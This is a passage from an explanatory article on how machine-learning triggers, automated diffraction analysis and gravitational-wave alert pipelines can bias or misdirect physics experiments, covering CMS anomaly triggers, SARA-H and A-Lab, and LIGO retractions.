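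After every 20,000 events, the controller compared the measured rate with the target and changed the threshold by

K₁ × e + K₂ × (e − previous e)

Here e is the difference between the measured rate and the target, and K₁ and K₂ are constants the team tuned on simulated data. Each batch covers about 10 minutes of the run, although the paper's figure is 12 minutes.

The rate fell steadily through the run with a fixed threshold but stayed close to the target with the controller, apart from random variation. Much of this variation arises because only about 50 events in each batch pass the threshold, and chance alone changes that number by about 14%. A real trigger would have far more events to work with.

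The team measured efficiency by mixing in simulated top quarks and a simulated exotic decay of the Higgs boson, matched to the pileup at each moment. Over the whole run, the controller kept up to 25% more of these signals than a fixed threshold did. The gain was up to about 70% when the background was also simulated.

The gain in practice would probably be smaller. The team set the fixed threshold at the start of the run, when pileup was highest, so the trigger left more and more capacity unused, whereas operators at the LHC already loosen some triggers as the beams fade. The autoencoder also received the number of collision points in each event, which the current first stage can't measure because it uses only calorimeter and muon data.

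### What an adaptive threshold can hide

Suppose part of the calorimeter becomes noisy, causing ordinary events to get high scores. With a fixed threshold, the trigger rate jumps and someone in the control room investigates. An adaptive controller instead raises the threshold until the rate returns to normal. The trigger then records mostly noise and rejects unusual events that it would have accepted before the fault. Emami and colleagues studied falling pileup but did not introduce such faults.

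An alarm on the threshold would help. Pileup largely determines where the threshold should be, so if the threshold moves while pileup doesn't, something else has changed. A facility could also run a second copy of the trigger with a fixed threshold, just to count events.

A controller can also shift capacity away from the search for unknown particles. In one version of the study, it managed both triggers and had to limit computation. Each event selected by the autoencoder took four times as much computation to process as one selected by jet momentum alone, so the controller came to rely mainly on jet momentum. The efficiency for the simulated signals barely fell, but those signals were only top quarks and one proposed Higgs decay, so the study did not measure losses of other signals.

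In another version, the team reserved half of the capacity for events that only the autoencoder selected. This protected the exploratory trigger, but the efficiency for top quarks nearly fell below its 90% target. People have to decide how much of a known signal to give up, and the controller only carries out that decision.

Physicists who use the data later will need to know which threshold applied to each event. Without that record, they can't calculate the efficiency, and a bias they could have corrected becomes permanent. Emami and colleagues list this record-keeping among the problems that still need work.

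### How CMS checks the networks

Zero-bias data are the main reference because the trigger's selection doesn't affect what they contain. CMS can run a network on them and compare the events the network would keep with those it would reject. This works well for common kinds of event, but the sample is unlikely to contain very rare ones.

CMS also compares the networks with the rest of the menu. Many of the events that only the networks select have a total jet momentum just below the point where a conventional trigger starts to keep everything, so the networks select events in a region that the menu misses. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that adding AXOL1TL at a rate of 1,000 events a second would increase the efficiency for one exotic Higgs decay by 46%.

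An event that no other trigger would have selected isn't necessarily interesting. In the 2023 trial, the highest-scoring event of this kind had seven jets, one muon and 75 vertices, the points from which particles emerge. Summers calls that number of vertices unusually high. The event may have stood out only because so many ordinary collisions overlapped.

Known particles provide another test. When a J/psi or a Z boson decays into two muons, physicists can calculate its mass from the muons' momenta, and many such decays form a peak at that mass. Both peaks appear in the events that AXOL1TL selected, although nobody gave the network the masses. The peak of the Z boson, which is rarer and heavier than the J/psi, stands out more than it does in zero-bias data. This is good evidence that the network selects real physics rather than electronic noise. It is weaker evidence that the network would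 find something new, since a conventional trigger also easily selects a Z boson that decays into two energetic muons.

During the 2023 trial, engineers also recorded the chip's decisions and checked them against a software copy of its arithmetic. The results matched 99% of the time, and most mismatches were in events near the thresholds, so they probably did little more harm than a slight change in the threshold would.

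The software copy will also be useful after the run. If a theorist proposes a new particle in 2035, physicists can simulate it, run the simulated events through the copy and calculate what share of them AXOL1TL would have kept in 2024. This measures the network's selection bias for that particle. It only works if CMS keeps every version of the network along with its thresholds.

### Does a learned trigger bias discovery?

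Physicists can't fully describe what an anomaly network has learned. If it has a blind spot, it could miss a new particle every time, and the recorded data would contain no sign of the particle.

Defenders of AI triggers can argue that every trigger discards almost everything, and that conventional triggers have blind spots because people wrote them with particular theories in mind. A CMS comparison using simulated collisions, described by Vami, supports the second point. A selection designed for two-prong jets improved the search for a particle that produces them, but it was much worse than no selection at all for a particle that produces three-prong jets. Five anomaly-detection methods improved the search for both particles, although a search designed for the right particle still did better.

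They can also point out that AXOL1TL and CICADA only add to the trigger menu, so an event that a conventional trigger accepts stays accepted whatever score a network gives it. As long as the networks take less than 1% of the trigger rate, they can hardly make the recorded data worse. In 2024, they kept almost 740 million events that CMS would otherwise have lost.

This second answer is convincing for the 2024 run, but it depends on the networks using only a small share of the trigger capacity. If a network received half, as in Emami and colleagues' test, other triggers would have to become stricter to make room. If it replaced a conventional trigger, CMS would lose events that it now keeps. The CMS Collaboration expects much broader use of machine learning in triggers after the LHC's upgrade, so these losses could become a practical concern around 2030.

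A conventional trigger's blind spots are easier to identify than those of an anomaly-detection network. If a conventional trigger requires a jet above a certain momentum, anyone can read the rule and see what it excludes. To find out what a network excludes, physicists have to simulate a specific particle and run it through a software copy of the network. They can do this for any theory they think of, but the networks are meant to detect particles that nobody has thought of. A search that finds nothing in the data the networks select can therefore rule out particular theories, but it can't show that nothing unusual happened.

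The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both networks give higher scores to events with many particles, high total energy or a large momentum imbalance, most of which the conventional triggers already collect. The networks would probably miss a new particle that left only a few faint traces, because an autoencoder can easily rebuild an event with little in it and would therefore give it a low score.

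Recording events at random avoids this bias, but it saves too few events to reliably capture rare processes. At 34 events a second, a process that happened 1,000 times in a year would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing even once in the randomly recorded (zero-bias) data.

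## Errors that choose the next measurement

*Feedback contamination* occurs when an error affects which data an experiment collects next. At a beamline, for example, software may misread an X-ray pattern and use that reading to choose the next measurement. A trigger error, by contrast, discards a collision that has already happened.

A one-off misreading does much less harm than feedback contamination. Suppose a team scans a fixed grid and the software mislabels one point. The raw pattern is still on disk and the error didn't change where the other points were measured, so better software can fix the map years later. After feedback contamination, better software can still correct the label, but it can't supply the measurements the program would have made if it had read the pattern correctly.

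### How one wrong reading steers a search

Suppose a sample has two regions, A and B, and a program is searching for the region with more of a certain crystal. Software estimates the crystal's share from each measurement. For each region, the program averages the estimates and adds an uncertainty bonus that starts at 0.2 and halves with every further measurement there. It then measures the region with the higher total.

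Region A is 50% crystal and region B is 80%. The software reads A correctly but misreads the first pattern from B as 10%.

| Measurements so far | Score for A | Score for B | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one in each region) | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | A |
| 3 | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| 4 | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.30 | A |

The score for A never falls below 0.50, so the program never returns to B. After 50 measurements, it has 49 consistent readings from A, the wrong region, and only one reading from B, which is bad. If the team had split the 50 measurements equally, the same mistake would have lowered the average for B from 80% to about 77%, still well above the average for A.

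### When the loop corrects itself

The program would have recovered if the software had marked its reading of B as uncertain. With a bonus of 0.5, B would have scored 0.60, and the program would have returned there after a few more measurements in A. A search can therefore recover from a wrong reading if the software reports the uncertainty accurately, but it may never correct the error if the software understates the uncertainty.

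The direction of the error matters too. If B contained 10% and the software reported 90%, the program would return to B at once, and the next reading would expose the mistake. But the program wouldn't recheck a reading that was too high but not the highest. If B contained none of the crystal and the software reported 20%, B would score 0.40, the program would stay in A, and the final map would wrongly show crystal in B.

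All of this assumes that the second reading is right. If the software misreads every pattern from B in the same way, measuring B again only makes the program more confident in the wrong reading. Averaging can't remove systematic errors for the same reason.

Real optimisers also use neighbouring points, so they may correct a wrong reading that disagrees with those around it. They can also measure wherever uncertainty is greatest, regardless of how promising a region looks. In the example, an optimiser that did this would alternate between A and B and soon find its mistake, but it would spend half its time in the poorer region.

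### A false patch in a map of bismuth and titanium oxides

*Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) describes SARA-H, a system that makes and maps thin films at Cornell's synchrotron. The film in its hardest test contained bismuth, titanium and oxygen, with the ratio of bismuth to titanium changing gradually across the wafer.

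A laser heats a narrow stripe of the film for a few milliseconds or less. The stripe then cools so fast that it keeps whatever crystal structure, or *phase*, has formed. An X-ray detector records 151 diffraction patterns across the stripe. Software called CrystalShift compares them with the patterns of known phases and assigns a probability to each possible combination of phases. The optimiser updates a map of which phase forms at which composition, temperature and heating time, then picks the next stripe. Each round takes about two minutes.

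The team ran 120 rounds. For the first 45, the optimiser searched in turn for each of 12 candidate phases. The researchers then removed some phases that seemed impossible to make this way, and for the last 50 rounds they kept only three. One goal was to find anatase, a form of titanium dioxide useful for driving chemical reactions with light.

The finished map has a large anatase region where the film is rich in titanium. It also has a false patch of anatase where the film is mostly bismuth, because CrystalShift misidentified the phase there and gave the wrong answer a high probability. The patch was still on the map after 120 rounds.

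Chang and colleagues point out the patch in the captions to their supplementary plots and write that a person can easily dismiss it afterwards. They don't say who first noticed it or when. Whoever did probably recognized it from the composition, since anatase is titanium dioxide and the film had little titanium there.

The patch may have survived for the same reason as the false 20% in the example. SARA-H picks stripes by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a new measurement should beat the best result so far. Expected improvement falls very quickly as the predicted result drops below that best. At equal uncertainty, it is about 1.5 million times smaller for a spot predicted to be five standard deviations below the best than for a spot one standard deviation below. SARA-H had found strong anatase on the titanium side by round 40. If the false patch looked clearly weaker, its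 expected improvement was probably too small for SARA-H to select it for testing.

Plots from rounds 5 and 20 also show faint anatase where there is none, and these traces are gone from later plots. Chang and colleagues attribute the change to the scaling. Each plot is scaled to its own maximum, so faint signals disappear once a strong one appears, even if the loop has not corrected the error.

Two safeguards might have caught the patch but did not. The team had adjusted CrystalShift's probabilities to match its error rate on 10,000 simulated patterns, but real films can differ from simulations. The team also tracked how well SARA-H was learning. In a simpler test on bismuth oxide alone, the team compared each interim map with one built from all 95 stripes. This kind of comparison can't reveal a mistake that is also in the final map.

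The false patch did little scientific harm, because the team's main finding about anatase, that bismuth helps to keep it from turning into another form of titanium dioxide, rests on data from the titanium-rich region. A missing phase would be harder to notice than a false one. Other researchers had reported a bismuth-titanium compound called sillenite in this system, but it wasn't among the 12 candidates, so the optimiser never chose a stripe to look for it. The team searched all the recorded patterns afterwards and found no sillenite. They suggest, plausibly, that a competing phase forms first and absorbs the titanium. This is decent evidence that sillenite is absent from the 120 stripes, but weaker evidence about the conditions between them.

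Chang and colleagues suggest that a future optimiser could seek out patterns it can't classify. That would help with phases missing from the list, but it would not have helped with the false anatase, which CrystalShift classified with confidence.

### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab is a robotic materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products by X-ray diffraction. It is not a physics experiment, but the case is relevant because beamlines also use X-ray diffraction, and there too the software's interpretation of a pattern determines what happens next.

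In 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The laboratory tried another recipe only when its software detected too little of the target in the product. If the software misclassified a failed recipe as a success, the laboratory stopped working on that compound, and no later experiment would expose the mistake.

Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues examined each of A-Lab's products in a 2024 *PRX Energy* paper and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated fitting of diffraction patterns was not yet reliable. They also thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. In these known compounds, different elements share positions in the crystal at random, whereas the predicted compounds had each element in its own position.

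Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, had already replied publicly when the criticism first appeared in late 2023. Ceder accepted that a person could fit the patterns better than the laboratory's software, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. A robot that plans a recipe, heats the powder and gets roughly the intended composition has done something useful, and the critics didn't refute that. But they have the stronger case against the paper's claim of new compounds, because that claim depended on telling an ordered crystal from a disordered one, which was the software's weak point.

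Ceder also helped develop a later tool, *Dara*, that addresses this weakness (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). Several combinations of phases can fit the same diffraction pattern, because some compounds have nearly identical structures and because peaks overlap. The program searches through combinations of up to five phases, fits each promising one to the full pattern, and reports every combination that fits well. For example, if a chemist hopes to have made a single new compound from two known ones, the program also tests whether a plain mixture of the two would explain the pattern. People then choose between the reported combinations, or further measurements distinguish them.

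Fei, McDermott and colleagues also warn that wrong readings early in a campaign may mislead AI decision-making more than they would human experts. An optimiser usually processes an odd result as data, whereas an expert would often suspect the measurement.

General-purpose language models can't yet reliably replace the expert. Wu and Sun (2027), in *AutoXRD*, tested ten recent models on 134 powder diffraction analysis tasks. The average score was 57.8 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 81.1. Newer models may do better. The models were relatively good at judging whether to accept a finished fit and worse at working out how much of each phase a sample contained, which is often the number an optimiser needs. Wu and Sun also point out that no single fit score proves a structure correct, since a wrong structure fitted to poor data can score better than an excellent one fitted to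 precise data.

### Acting on a preliminary image

The Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's X-ray facility, has a neural network called DONUT that analyses data from scanning X-ray nanodiffraction microscopy. This technique scans a tightly focused beam across a sample and records a diffraction pattern at each point, which reveals the local crystal structure. Scientists used to compare measured patterns with simulated ones by hand, which often took weeks or months. AZoNano's *Researchers Use Unsupervised AI to Transform Nanoscale Materials Research* (2026) reports that DONUT gives results during the experiment, sometimes hundreds of times faster than older methods.

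DONUT learns directly from the experiment's own data, without labelled examples, using a built-in physical model of how the focused beam interacts with the material. Users can train it on the first scans and change what it predicts during the experiment. This avoids some of the trouble that ptychography networks have with unfamiliar beams. But if the scan moves to a part of the sample unlike the one used for training, the network may again be processing patterns that were absent from its training data.

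Argonne's announcement calls DONUT accurate but gives figures only for its speed. Accuracy figures exist for BraggNN, an earlier Argonne network that finds the exact positions of diffraction peaks. On a titanium alloy, it located crystal grains with about 15% less uncertainty than conventional fitting and ran 50 to 350 times as fast, according to the Advanced Photon Source's *BraggNN Deep Learning for X-ray Diffraction Microscopy* (2022). Another predecessor, NanobeamNN, analysed the same kind of scan as DONUT. *Deep Learning of Structural Morphology Imaged by Scanning X-ray Diffraction Microscopy* (2024) compared it with conventional fitting on simulated scans, where the true strain (how far the crystal is stretched or squeezed) is known at every point.

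Users who choose the next measurement from an image need to know more than the network's average accuracy. They measure where the image looks unusual, and errors also look unusual. Suppose a network is right at 99% of 10,000 points and mistakenly reports high strain at the other 100. If the sample has 50 truly strained points and the network finds them all, two-thirds of the 150 points it reports as highly strained are false. Most warnings of a rare disruption are wrong for the same reason.

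Suppose a user sees a streak of high strain in a preliminary image and spends the last six hours of beam time scanning it closely. If the streak is an artefact, careful analysis of the intact raw patterns will show this a month later. The user will then have a correct, detailed map of an ordinary piece of crystal, but no close scan of the part that mattered. A user can also wrongly conclude from a preliminary image that the experiment has worked and it's time to change the sample, or that it has failed.

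Still, when the analysis took weeks, users had to choose their scans without it. An image that is occasionally wrong is probably better than none, as long as the user checks any surprising feature before spending the rest of the shift on it. Running the slow conventional analysis on a few patterns from the streak is a better check than repeating the scan, and takes far less time than analysing every pattern.

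### Papers, databases and training data

A wrong phase label can outlast the experiment. Chang and colleagues marked their false patch as false, but someone who downloads the map without its captions will see two anatase regions. The A-Lab claims spread through the scientific press before the critique came out.

Programs such as Dara identify a phase by comparing its pattern with known structures from databases, so if someone adds a compound that was never made, these programs can wrongly identify it in other samples. Dara removes duplicates and discards structures that theory predicts to be very unstable, but these filters would not reliably catch the kind of error alleged at A-Lab. Theory had predicted that the targets there would be stable, and an ordered version of a disordered compound may not count as a duplicate.

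Many neural networks for identifying phases also train on patterns simulated from database structures. Fei, McDermott and colleagues describe one that trained on about 700,000 patterns from 23,000 structures, or about 30 per structure. One wrong structure would therefore produce about 30 wrong training examples. These would be too small a share of the total to change the overall accuracy much, but the network would learn to recognise a compound that may not exist.

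In a self-driving laboratory, a misread result can affect the choice of the next sample within days. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of A-Lab, which made 352 samples in a search for battery materials. Software passes the X-ray results and measured conductivity of every sample to language-model agents, which propose the next ones. A misread result stays in the data for the rest of the campaign, and in the later stages, a statistical model that suggests candidates to the agents also trains on it.

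The success rate rose from 1.33% in the agents' first 75 proposed samples to 5.33% in their last 75, or from one success to four. With so few successes, one or two misread patterns could change the apparent trend and give the agents a false idea of what works.

As a partial safeguard, one of the laboratory's agents looks for results that differ from those of similar samples, suggests a reason and designs an experiment to test it. This should catch some misreadings, because a wrong label often differs from the labels of similar samples. It is less likely to catch one that matches what everyone expected. According to the critics, most of the errors at A-Lab in 2023 were of that kind, because the software reported the compounds that A-Lab had set out to make.

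### Is steering worth the errors?

The main argument for steering is that beam time is too scarce to use on empty areas. Argonne National Laboratory's *Data analysis at the speed of light source experiments* makes this argument and adds that rapid analysis lets users adjust samples and refine hypotheses while they still have the beam.

In simulations based on their bismuth-titanium data, Chang and colleagues found that steered searches were two to five times as fast as random sampling at finding the best conditions for making a phase. They also tested SARA-H on tin oxide films that another researcher had already mapped with a grid of 105 stripes. SARA-H's maps agreed well with the grid after 26 stripes on one film and 36 on another. Chang and colleagues report a saving of more than tenfold because the maps were already fairly good after fewer than ten stripes, but the saving was three- to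 fourfold based on the stripes SARA-H actually used.

The argument against steering is that other people can later use unsteered data to answer questions that nobody had asked when it was collected. The tin oxide grid, for example, let the team check SARA-H's maps more thoroughly than they otherwise could have. Physicists can reanalyse steered data too, as the A-Lab critics did, but only for the places the program selected. They also have to allow for how it selected them. If two-thirds of the measurements contain anatase, that may only be because the program was searching for it.

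Beam time is scarcer in some experiments than in others. Chang and colleagues estimate that a wafer has room for about 600 stripes and that SARA-H could fill it in 20 hours. Their 120 steered rounds would take about four of those hours, so a team with two days of beam time could steer first and then cover the rest of the wafer evenly. But adding variables soon makes a full grid impossible. The tin oxide grid covered only temperature and heating time. Repeating it at ten compositions would take 1,050 stripes, more than the wafer can hold.

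Letting an AI choose the next measurement is easiest to defend when the aim is to find something, because the team can confirm a discovery by measuring it again. It is harder to defend when the aim is to make a complete map or show that something is absent, because the conclusion depends on regions the program was unlikely to measure.

### Reserving some measurements

A team can get much of the benefit of both approaches by reserving some measurements for points the model did not choose. Random points serve the same purpose as zero-bias data at a collider. They show how often the map is wrong overall and give later models training data that the search did not distort.

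There seems to be no direct measurement of what this costs, but the SARA-H simulations allow an estimate. Let f be the share of measurements that the team reserves and s the speed advantage of steering over random sampling. If a random point still contributes 1/s as much to the search as a steered one, the search runs at

(1 − f) + f / s

of its full speed. With 10% reserved and a speed advantage of two to five, the speed is 92–95%, so the search takes roughly 5–9% longer. Even if the reserved points contributed nothing to the search, it would take only about 11% longer. For SARA-H, 10% means 12 stripes out of 120, or about 24 minutes.

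Reserving samples takes more time where each measurement is slow. At the newer A-Lab, a heating cycle takes 21 hours on average, and the two furnaces hold up to six samples each. Reserving 10% of the 352 samples would occupy both furnaces for at least two and a half days.

A small reserve won't find small errors, however. If a false patch covers a share v of the map, the chance that at least one of n random points lands in it is

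1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

Twelve points have a 46% chance of hitting a patch that covers 5% of the map and an 11% chance of hitting one that covers 1%. The team would need 45 points, more than a third of the SARA-H campaign, for a 90% chance of hitting the larger patch.

A quicker check is to take a few measurements in every separate patch on the map, including patches the optimiser no longer samples. Measuring a single stripe in the bismuth-rich patch might have exposed the false anatase in two minutes. These checks can't replace the random points, because they test only the phases shown on the map and would not reveal one that the software missed. Data from both kinds of point also need a second interpretation that doesn't rely on the same software, such as a person's fit or a test of whether the result is physically possible. Otherwise, CrystalShift could misidentify a new pattern from the same patch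 as anatase again.

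## False alerts that other observatories act on

A false gravitational-wave alert misdirects telescopes around the world, while a misread X-ray pattern affects only the beamline that recorded it. The collaboration that sent the alert can withdraw it to prevent further waste, but astronomers can't recover the time they spent on an empty patch of sky or the observations they gave up to look there. Such an alert is a *retractable error*, a wrong output that the sender can withdraw after others have begun to act on it.

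Gravitational-wave observatories keep their data, unlike collider experiments, which discard the collisions their triggers reject. Physicists search the data again months later, with final calibration and some of the noise removed. They can therefore check most alerts against this more careful analysis and see how often the fast analysis was wrong.

### From a detector to a telescope

The two LIGO detectors in the United States and Virgo in Italy record *strain*, the change in the relative length of their arms divided by the arm length. Several search programs analyze the strain data in parallel. Most use matched filtering, which compares the data with a large set of predicted waveforms, called templates. The main search in PyCBC Live uses about 700,000 templates. Coherent WaveBurst searches for bursts of energy that appear in several detectors at once, and Aframe uses a neural network.

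A search that finds a candidate uploads it to a shared database. As Sharma Chaudhary and colleagues explain, software groups candidates within a second of each other, chooses one to represent the group, adds a map of where the signal probably came from, and sends a public notice. Astronomers or their telescopes' software then decide whether to observe that part of the sky.

Astronomers hope to repeat the success of GW170817, a merger of two neutron stars detected in 2017. Telescopes found its glowing debris. *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (Panther, Moncrieff and Button, 2026) describes how such events let astronomers study the matter left behind and measure how fast the universe is expanding. The map for GW170817 covered 31 square degrees. Maps in *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the latest catalogue of detections, range from 6 square degrees to more than 10,000, about a quarter of the sky.

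### What a false-alarm rate promises

A candidate's *false-alarm rate* is how often noise alone would produce a candidate that the same search ranks at least as high. PyCBC Live estimates this rate by shifting one detector's data in time by longer than a gravitational wave takes to travel between the two sites. Any match between the shifted data and the other detector's data must be a coincidence, so the number of matches shows how often noise resembles a signal.

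The collaboration sends a notice if the rate is below 2.3 in 100,000 per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is

0.000023 × 86,400 ≈ 2 per day

The stricter threshold for significant candidates depends on the number of searches. If N searches may each raise one significant false alarm every N months, together they raise

N × (1/N) = 1 per month

With five searches, each may raise one every five months.

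The lower threshold has no such correction, so five searches could send up to ten false notices a day. In the first part of the fourth observing run, from May 2023 to January 2024, the searches announced 1,702 candidates, about seven a day. *GWTC-4.0* (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis found 128 candidates more likely to be real than noise, eight of which were not among the 1,702. So only about 7% of the announced candidates were probably real. Of the 93 significant ones, the later analysis confirmed 77, or 83%, at a false-alarm rate below one a year. An astronomer who responds only to significant notices is therefore much less likely to follow up a false one than an astronomer who responds to every notice.

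### Twenty retractions

| | First part, May 2023 to January 2024 | Second part, April 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates announced | 1,702 | 1,820 |
| Significant candidates | 93 | 114 |
| Retracted | 11 | 9 |
| Retracted early warnings | 4 | 3 |
| Other retractions, all significant in one search only | 7 | 6 |

The two parts lasted about eight and ten months. At one significant false alarm a month, the collaboration should have expected roughly eight and ten false alarms, or slightly fewer because the detectors were not always running. The 11 and 9 retractions are close to that, so most of them seem to result from the chosen threshold rather than from something going wrong.

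None of the 20 retracted candidates reappeared in the later analysis, which suggests that the reviewers didn't withdraw any real signals. They may have missed some false ones. In the first part, the later analysis didn't confirm another five significant alerts at a false-alarm rate below one a year, but the collaboration never retracted them. If all five were noise, 17% of the significant alerts were false, compared with the 12% it retracted.

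The early warnings came from separate searches, and the collaboration withdrew seven of them because the full searches found no matching signal. *LIGO Detector Characterization* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) gives physical causes for some of the table's nine retractions in the second part. Scattered light, which is laser light that bounces off a moving surface and rejoins the main beam, prompted three of them. It gets worse when the ground shakes. Vibrations picked up by accelerometers at the site contributed to a fourth. In all four cases, reviewers also had doubts about how the searches had performed.

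A live search is vulnerable to such noise because it can use only data already recorded. PyCBC Live updates its noise model daily from the previous 20 days of data, so the model doesn't include a disturbance that first appears that day. *The MBTA Pipeline for Detecting Compact Binary Coalescences* (2025), which describes another matched-filter search, credits better handling of noise with reducing retractions since the third observing run.

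Neither catalogue blames AI for any of the retractions, and the five searches that they count do not include Aframe.

Astronomers also spend telescope time on real mergers without finding anything. Abac and colleagues report no confident sighting by any other kind of observatory of any candidate from the first part of the run. Nearly all of those candidates were pairs of black holes, which are not expected to give off much light. An observatory that followed every significant alert would therefore have spent only a small part of its unproductive time on retracted ones.

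### Testing on recorded data with added signals

Because developers can't wait for real mergers to find out what a search misses, they add simulated signals with known timing and properties to recorded detector data, then replay the data as if it were live. The recordings contain real noise, including glitches, and developers can count every simulated signal the search misses.

*PyCBC Live Search for Compact Binary Mergers* reports a test of the search's latest version. When both LIGO detectors were running, it found 1,979 of 2,495 sufficiently strong signals (79%) at a false-alarm rate below one a year, compared with 51% for the previous version. When only one detector was running, the latest version found 19%.

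A replay is much less informative about false alarms. Several of these tests use the same recording of about 40 days, in which a set of searches at the usual threshold should produce one or two significant false alarms. A test that short can hardly distinguish a rate of one false alarm a month from a rate of two. The added signals also follow current theory, so the tests don't measure how well a search would find a merger that the theory describes wrongly.

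### Neural networks in the alert system

Aframe learned to distinguish data that contain a simulated merger from noise alone. Because it has no templates, it doesn't produce the measurements that BAYESTAR, the usual mapping program, needs to locate a source. Instead, a second neural network, AMPLFI, uses a few seconds of strain data to generate about 10,000 possible combinations of mass, distance and direction, with more of them where the source is more likely to be. It generates them by transforming random numbers from a bell curve, a method called a normalising flow. Software then turns the combinations into a map. The analysis takes about two seconds.

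An error in the sky map does as much harm as a false alert, because telescopes will search the wrong place for a real signal. Marx, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-free inference for gravitational-wave data analysis and public alerts*, compared AMPLFI with BAYESTAR on 1,233 simulated black-hole mergers added to recorded data. For each merger, they measured how much sky a telescope would have to search, starting with the most likely spot, before it reached the source. The two programs did about equally well.

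Marx and colleagues also tested whether AMPLFI would keep working as the detectors' noise changed. An earlier version trained on a fraction of a day of data and used a single noise estimate throughout. The new version trained on about two months of data and receives a fresh estimate from the 64 seconds before each piece of data it analyzes. Without retraining it, they gave it four sets of 1,000 simulated signals, each set added to about a day of real noise. The first day came right after the training period and the last came 11 weeks later. In every set, the regions on the maps contained the source as often as they should (90% of the time for a 90% region, for example), within the expected random variation. The maps were as precise at the end as at the start.

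This is better evidence about drift than there is for most of the models in earlier sections. Retraining takes about ten days, so a facility could easily replace the network before 11 weeks had passed. But four days from one observing run can't show how the network would cope with a major change to the detectors, and the simulated signals had the same range of properties as those in training. AMPLFI also handles only pairs of black holes, while astronomers most want accurate maps for neutron stars. It has been following up Aframe's live candidates since at least August 2025.

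Other networks look for glitches, which can imitate a signal. In the first part of the run, the LIGO detectors had about one glitch a minute, and more than 30% of the candidates in the catalogue were close to a glitch. *GSpyNetTree-O4* (Álvarez-López, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that helped reviewers throughout the run. For each candidate, it plots the data in four images of frequency against time, covering between half a second and four seconds. One of three networks, chosen by the estimated mass of the source, then gives the probability of a signal and of each common kind of glitch.

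On test data, the networks detected 95–98% of glitches and gave false warnings on 3–4% of glitch-free samples. If 30% of live candidates are near a glitch, more than 90% of their warnings should be correct.

A signal can be real even when there is a glitch nearby, as with GW170817, which a loud glitch overlapped. The classifier's predecessor could give only one label to each candidate. When a signal and a glitch appeared together, it labelled more than 60% of the signals as glitches alone. It also did worse when the background noise differed from its training data, which came from only a few days. The new version can report both a signal and a glitch, and it was trained with nearly 3,000 quiet stretches from the third observing run, but people still decide whether to retract an alert.

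### Does agreement between searches prove a signal?

The retractions support trusting a candidate that several searches have found. Apart from the early warnings, every retracted alert was significant in only one search. This pattern may be partly circular, since reviewers probably treat detection by only one search as a reason for doubt.

Agreement between two searches is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each search misclassifies one glitch in 100 as a signal. If their errors are independent, both will misclassify one glitch in 10,000. If half of the glitches that one search misclassifies also fool the other, both will misclassify about one in 200, which makes their agreement about 50 times weaker as evidence.

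Searches share errors because they analyze the same strain data. *SGNL* (2025) describes a replay in which a new search and an established one, GstLAL, both flagged the same event in the Livingston detector. The estimated false-alarm rate was one in about 89 million years for GstLAL and one in about 58 million years for the new search. The event was probably scattered light. Only Livingston recorded it, although all three detectors were running. The developers wanted to check that the two programs gave consistent results, so their agreement was far from independent confirmation. The example also shows that a very low estimated false-alarm rate is reliable only if the noise model used to calculate it is accurate.

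Searches that share errors produce fewer false alerts in total. The limit of one significant false alarm a month applies to the combined false alarms from all searches, but a glitch that fools three searches at once produces only one false alert. However, the more their errors overlap, the weaker their agreement is as evidence of a real signal.

Agreement between detectors is stronger evidence than agreement between programs searching the same detector's data. The two LIGO sites are about 3,000 kilometres apart, so local disturbances rarely produce matching signals at both within the hundredth of a second that a gravitational wave takes to travel between them. But requiring two detectors would lose real signals. Only Livingston's data contributed to the detection of GW230529, a probable merger of a neutron star and a black hole. Three search programs found the signal, so a mistake in one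 program was unlikely to explain it, but their agreement couldn't rule out a fault in the detector.

Requiring several searches to agree would also lose signals. *GWTC-5.0* includes a candidate from 30 December 2024 that only one of the catalogue's four searches, GstLAL, reported. GstLAL estimated the candidate's false-alarm rate at less than one per 100,000 years. For another candidate, GstLAL estimated a false-alarm rate of 350 per year, while PyCBC estimated about one every 13 years.

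Aframe's false alerts may be partly independent of those from template-based searches, since a network without templates is likely to be triggered by somewhat different noise. Researchers would have to count how often the same glitch triggers both kinds of search to measure that independence. Aframe can't protect against noise that looks like a merger in the strain data.

### Is an early warning worth the risk?

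Light from a neutron-star merger can fade within seconds to days, so a telescope already pointing at the source could record light that later ones miss. PyCBC Live's early-warning search looks for two neutron stars slowly approaching each other and can report them up to about 60 seconds before they merge.

A minute before the merger, a signal has reached only about 31% of its final signal-to-noise ratio. GW170817 finished at 32, so it would have been at about 10, which is still clear. Most signals are much weaker. Signal strength is inversely proportional to distance, so with the same threshold, the search can detect a merger a minute ahead only within 31% of the usual distance. That sphere has 0.31³, or about 3%, of the usual volume, so it contains about 3% of the mergers that the full search could find. A lower threshold would catch more of them but let in more noise. To save time, the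 search also uses a simpler method of ranking candidates.

Early warnings made up 7 of the 20 retractions. Astronomers are most likely to act on these false alerts, because early-warning searches look only for systems that might give off light. The catalogue for the first part of the run contains no merger of two neutron stars, so any early warning of one during that period was almost certainly false.

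Acting on an early warning still seems worth the risk for a small robotic telescope. The full search usually reports 12 to 20 seconds after a merger. If a warning comes a minute before the merger and the full search has found nothing a minute and a half after the warning, the telescope can return to its previous target after losing only a few minutes. A large telescope halfway through an hour-long exposure could lose the whole hour, so it would do better to wait for the full search. The collaboration can help both kinds of telescope by labelling early warnings clearly and retracting false ones quickly, since the time lost depends mostly on how long a false alert goes unretracted.

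## Checking an output before it is used

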